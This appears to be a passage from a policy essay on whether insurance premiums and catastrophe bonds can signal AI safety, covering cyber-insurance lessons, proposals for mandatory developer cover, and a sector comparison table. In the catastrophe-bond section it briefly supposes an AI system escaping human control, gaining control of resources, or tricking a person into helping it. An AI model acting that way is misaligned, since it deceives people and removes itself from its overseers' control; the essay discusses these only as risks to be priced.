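Insurers also didn't know which safeguards to demand. After an attack, the lawyers they supplied sometimes kept details of the company's defenses out of written records, because victims might use those details in a lawsuit. This protected the company from liability but left insurers without the information they needed to prevent the next attack. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to behave similarly, for instance by requiring symbolic safeguards that would look good in court. They make an exception for driverless cars, because crashes are public and common enough to measure. For other AI, they would start with laws that make companies report risks and incidents, such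 as the one California passed in 2025.

Trout and colleagues (2026) reply in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously, and they have agreed to require controls such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). Tech Policy Press also credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. But Trout and colleagues admit that insurers might have blunted the ransomware surge if they had insisted on it much earlier. The two sides therefore disagree more about how quickly insurers can learn than about the past. AI insurers can copy the scanning and the minimum controls from the start, but they still have to find out which controls work on AI agents.

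Trout also argues that crude premiums are useful because they rise with activity. A company that doubles the number of customers its agent serves will pay more, which discourages reckless expansion. This is a reasonable argument that insurance can limit risky growth. But premiums based only on size and industry don't measure safety, because a careful company and a careless one of the same size in the same industry would pay the same.

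### When insurers reduce harm

Trout's framework for predicting when insurers reduce harm starts with how careful a company would be without insurance. If customers can judge a product and will leave after an accident, the company already has good reason to take care, and insurance might only weaken that incentive. Insurers have more room to reduce harm if the company couldn't pay for the damage, expects a government bailout, is racing its competitors or is too optimistic about rare disasters.

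Insurers put far more effort into a few large customers than into many small ones, because inspecting a small business costs more than it saves. Trout's contacts in insurance told him that policies with limits above about $100 million get much more attention. Mutual insurers and specialists also do better than general insurers, partly because they know the industry they insure.

Research on pollution insurance fits the framework. Insurance against frequent, small spills sometimes seems to have made companies more careless, while insurance against large accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, seems to have made them more careful.

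By this reasoning, most deployers will get little help from their insurers. A dentist who uses an AI agent to book appointments, for example, will buy a standard policy and answer a few questions. Insurers have much more reason to study a leading AI developer, but the developer may insure itself through a captive, an insurer it owns, which gives it no independent check. Trout would therefore require a few leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes and bar them from using captives. He thinks the ordinary insurance market would struggle to supply much more than $500 million, so he wants the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If they refused, the government could make insurers set up a joint pool.

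He also wants developers to be liable for these catastrophes even if they weren't negligent. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covered the whole industry could keep claims down by keeping standards low.

### Why ordinary premiums say almost nothing about extreme risk

Some experts worry that advanced AI could help terrorists make biological weapons, disable a power grid or escape human control. An ordinary premium contains almost no information about such events. If system B's accident cost $1 trillion instead of $1 billion, the expected insured loss under a $25 million limit would still be $2,500. Many policies would exclude such an event, which would reduce the insured loss to zero.

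Shavell's point about firms with few assets also applies to the largest AI developers. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that if an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy.

Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose getting a price from investors instead of insurers. (Daniel Reti runs Exona Lab, a start-up that measures AI risk.) They adapt the catastrophe bond, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. It would work like this:

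1. The developer sets up a separate legal entity, and investors pay money into it by buying bonds.
2. The entity keeps the money in safe assets.
3. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, which is similar to a premium.
4. If a defined catastrophe happens, some or all of the money goes toward the damage and the investors lose it. Otherwise they get it back.

The coupon consists of the expected loss plus a multiple of it that rewards investors for taking the risk:

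coupon = expected loss × (1 + risk multiple)

Past catastrophe bonds have had multiples of about 2 to 5. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year and a multiple of 4 to 6, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. They suppose that five leading developers might each pay about $10 million a year, which would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. They think this cover could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

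The 2% is an assumption, but once investors were trading the bonds, outsiders could use the formula in reverse to estimate the expected loss. If a bond paid 12% and the multiple was between 2 and 6, investors would expect to lose between 1.7% and 4% of their money a year. The price would also respond quickly to news. Suppose a $100 bond with a year left pays a $12 coupon, and investors use a multiple of 5. If they raised their estimate of the expected loss from 2% to 4%, they would want a return of 24%, and the price would fall to about $90. Anyone could see the drop, whereas a private premium might not change until the next renewal.

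There are two problems with using the price this way. Investors would probably lose money on the bonds just as technology shares were crashing, so they might demand a higher coupon for that reason alone. Reti and Weil would also adjust each developer's coupon according to an independent index of its safety practices. That would reward safer developers, but it would give outsiders no information beyond the index.

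The hardest part is defining the catastrophe. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of resources above a set amount, would be faster, but someone would have to decide what counts as control. One reader of the proposal asked what would happen if the AI tricked a person into helping it. Reti and Weil suggest setting the money aside when the event occurs and paying it out after a court confirms liability.

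The price of a single bond would also indicate the chance of a catastrophe but not its size, because investors would lose the same $500 million whether the damage was $1 billion or $1 trillion. A series of bonds with payout thresholds of $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion in damage would give more information. No bond's price could reflect the risk of human extinction, because investors wouldn't ask for extra interest to cover an event that left nobody to collect the money.

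Reti and Weil say that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, this would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators assumed. But investors could also stay away because they couldn't understand the trigger.

### When a premium is a usable signal

A customer or regulator could reasonably use a premium to compare the safety of two systems under these conditions:

- The policy explicitly covers AI losses, and the limit is higher than nearly any loss the system could cause.
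- The law makes the policyholder pay for most of the harm.
- The insurer has enough claims or realistic tests to tell good systems from bad ones, and some of the evidence comes from outside the manufacturer.
- The insurer risks its own money and isn't selling at a loss to gain customers.
- Outsiders can see the price and adjust it for the limit, the deductible, the type of work and the amount of use.

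No sector meets all of them yet.

| Use of AI | Does insurance cover most of the likely harm? | Can insurers measure failures? | Can outsiders see prices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi fleets | Mostly, apart from very large awards and faults across a fleet | Yes for Waymo, much less for others | No |
| Supervised self-driving in private cars | Ordinary crashes, up to the driver's limit | Yes, with the carmaker's data | Partly |
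| Fraud detection and other predictions with a guaranteed accuracy | Only the shortfall below the guarantee | Yes | No |
| Customer service | Often, though many mistakes may fall below the deductible | Roughly, from tests | No |
| Legal, financial or medical agents that act alone | Uncertain, since one repeated mistake could exceed the limit | Barely | No |
| The most capable general-purpose models | No | No | No |

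Driving is where premiums come closest to showing how safe an AI system is, because crashes are frequent, public and usually small enough to insure. But outsiders can't use the prices they see to judge autonomous driving, because Lemonade's discount is for supervised driving and Waymo doesn't publish what it pays for insurance.

Insurers could give outsiders better information by publishing test results. IIHS, the car insurers' research body, crash-tests new cars and publishes a rating for each model, so buyers can compare cars without knowing what anyone paid to insure them. The risk of death or serious injury in a rollover is 27% lower in cars from 2010 to 2016 than in cars from the late 1990s, and Trout and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to design changes that the ratings prompted.
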